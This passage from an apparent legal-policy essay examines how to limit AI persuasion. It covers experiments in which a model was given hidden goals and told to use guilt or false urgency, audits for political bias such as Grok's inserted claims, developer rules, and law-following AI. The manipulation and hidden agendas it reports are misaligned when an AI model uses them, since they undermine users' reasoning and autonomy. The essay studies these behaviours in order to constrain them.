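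For some participants, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. For others, they gave it only the hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone. An AI judge looked for eight techniques in the policy conversations. It found at least one in 30.3% of the model's replies when the model was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. A ban on deception therefore doesn't prevent manipulation.

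More manipulation did not reliably produce more persuasion. In the policy conversations, participants were about equally likely to change their beliefs whether or not the model was told to manipulate them. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, and attacks on other groups with more. The model was most effective on investments and least on health, and its results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States.

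These findings matter for the choice between legal models because a developer that measured only changes in belief would miss a system that tried to manipulate people but did it badly, while measuring only techniques would miss a system that greatly changed people's beliefs with relentless, one-sided facts. Akbulut and colleagues count manipulation as a harm in itself because it interferes with a person's reasoning, and they count any resulting damage as a separate harm. A developer could adopt the same division by banning manipulative techniques outright and investigating large effects whatever their cause.

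The stakes in the tests were small because researchers could not ethically persuade participants to make a ruinous investment. Researchers also cannot learn much about influence on a whole society from a conversation with one person. El-Sayed and colleagues add that the methods are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite sound medical research and shame a client about his body in the same session.

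### A limit on influence across many users

A rule for case (d) would have to apply to a system's answers as a whole. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could repeatedly send a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers become more political. Such an audit would easily have detected the change in the chatbot Grok in May 2025, when it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball. An auditor could find subtler bias by asking about two rival tax plans in identical words and comparing the facts the system mentions.

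The comparison would not be conclusive, because one plan may really be worse, and an accurate answer would then contain more facts against it. An auditor who insisted on equal numbers would push the system towards false balance. It might be better to require the developer to give a good reason for any consistent difference, much as a court requires an explanation for a suspiciously large gift. No voter would then need to justify a change of mind.

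It is also hard to say how much influence is too much. People change their opinions without AI. Carroll and colleagues warn against treating every departure from a person's original views as harm, because a good news service changes beliefs too. They discuss comparing users' views with an estimate of how those views would have developed without the system. Velez and colleagues' group with an unmodified chatbot served a similar purpose. A developer could run such a comparison before a major change to its model, but would need a very large sample to detect a shift of one point.

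Carroll and colleagues also discuss removing a system's incentive to change people. A recommendation system rewarded for long-term engagement can score higher by making users more predictable, and its designers could penalise this influence in training. The law of persuasion has no equivalent, because judges cannot redesign a human persuader's motives. This approach would help when a system shifts opinion by accident, but not when the company itself wants to shift opinion.

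Another possible safeguard is to require an AI system to give the best reply to its own case whenever it argues about a contested question. Sarra (2026), in *Legal Persuasion in the Age of AI*, distinguishes persuasion, the psychological effect of winning someone over, from persuasiveness, an argument's ability to withstand rational objections. The experiments measured only whether people changed their minds. Including the best reply would give users a chance to see whether the system's selected facts held up. The rule would make answers longer and duller, and it would be absurd for questions that the evidence has settled.

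### Rules that developers have written

Some of these ideas already appear in the documents that companies use to guide their models. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) tells its model, Claude, never to "psychologically manipulate users against their own interests", and gives false urgency, threats and the exploitation of emotions as examples. Businesses that build products on Claude cannot switch this protection off. The document also says that Claude should not tell lies, even white lies, or pursue hidden agendas. Claude should volunteer information a user would probably want and, by default, should not share its own opinions on contested political topics such as abortion.

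Anthropic's constitution for Claude is stricter about direct harm than about harm caused through a third party's free actions. Anthropic treats the third party's free choice as one consideration among several, whereas in *Kennedy* it was a complete excuse. Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to help anyone who has clearly shown an intention to harm others. This restriction resembles the English offence of assisting a crime that one believes will happen.

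These rules cover more of the four cases than any single legal doctrine does. A system that followed them would not call for arson or spread the rumour about the bank. It would also have trouble carrying out case (d), since selecting facts to shift voters means pursuing a hidden agenda and conflicts with the duty to volunteer useful information. Ruth's case is less clear because, although her assistant plainly exploited her emotions, people will disagree about whether a gift to a good charity was against her interests.

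OpenAI reorganised its guidance, the Model Spec, in October 2026. The company's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists five values on which the document now rests: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within boundaries that OpenAI sets. Human agency bears most directly on persuasion, because a user who has not asked an AI to change his politics has an interest in keeping control of them. A broad value can cover tactics that no legislator has thought of, but it is harder for an outside auditor to check than a ban on a named technique.

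How well a company's rules limit its AI depends on its training methods and its willingness to keep the rules. The company can change them at any time, and users usually have no direct way to enforce them, although a regulator might treat a broken public promise as deceptive. The rules are weakest in case (d), where the company itself may want to influence people.

### Law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of criminal and constitutional law, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. An agent would serve the person instructing it but refuse to break the law for them. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the law could place duties on AI agents without giving them rights, which would avoid treating software as a person.

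One advantage of the proposal is that a legislature has more authority than a company to decide what an agent may do, and the public can read the law and vote to change it. The proposal would also stop an agent from splitting a bombing into innocent-looking jobs for the people it hires.

Obeying existing law, however, is too weak a limit on persuasion. Sarra observes that the law does not regulate persuasion as such and typically applies only where someone's freedom to decide was impaired. An agent could follow every criminal statute and still persuade Ruth to give away her savings, since undue influence usually only makes a gift reversible. It could carry out case (d) without breaking any law that clearly applies. In the United States, it could also advocate violence slowly, in ways the incitement test does not cover.

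The law tolerates these things partly because human persuaders have limits. A campaigner gets tired, can hold only a few conversations a day and risks losing friends if he manipulates them. An AI system can talk to millions at once, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments it put far more information into each conversation than the debaters could. It also doesn't need the protection the law gives nervous speakers.

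O'Keefe and colleagues could reply that their proposal sets a minimum. It doesn't prevent a developer from adding a duty of loyalty, a ban on manipulative techniques or an audit for political bias. But those additions would then supply most of the limits in cases (b) and (d), and the developer would again be writing its own rules.

Because the crime of solicitation requires criminal intent, a limit modeled on it could also allow an AI agent with no criminal purpose to tell a user to burn down a substation, unless the developer banned such statements regardless of intent.
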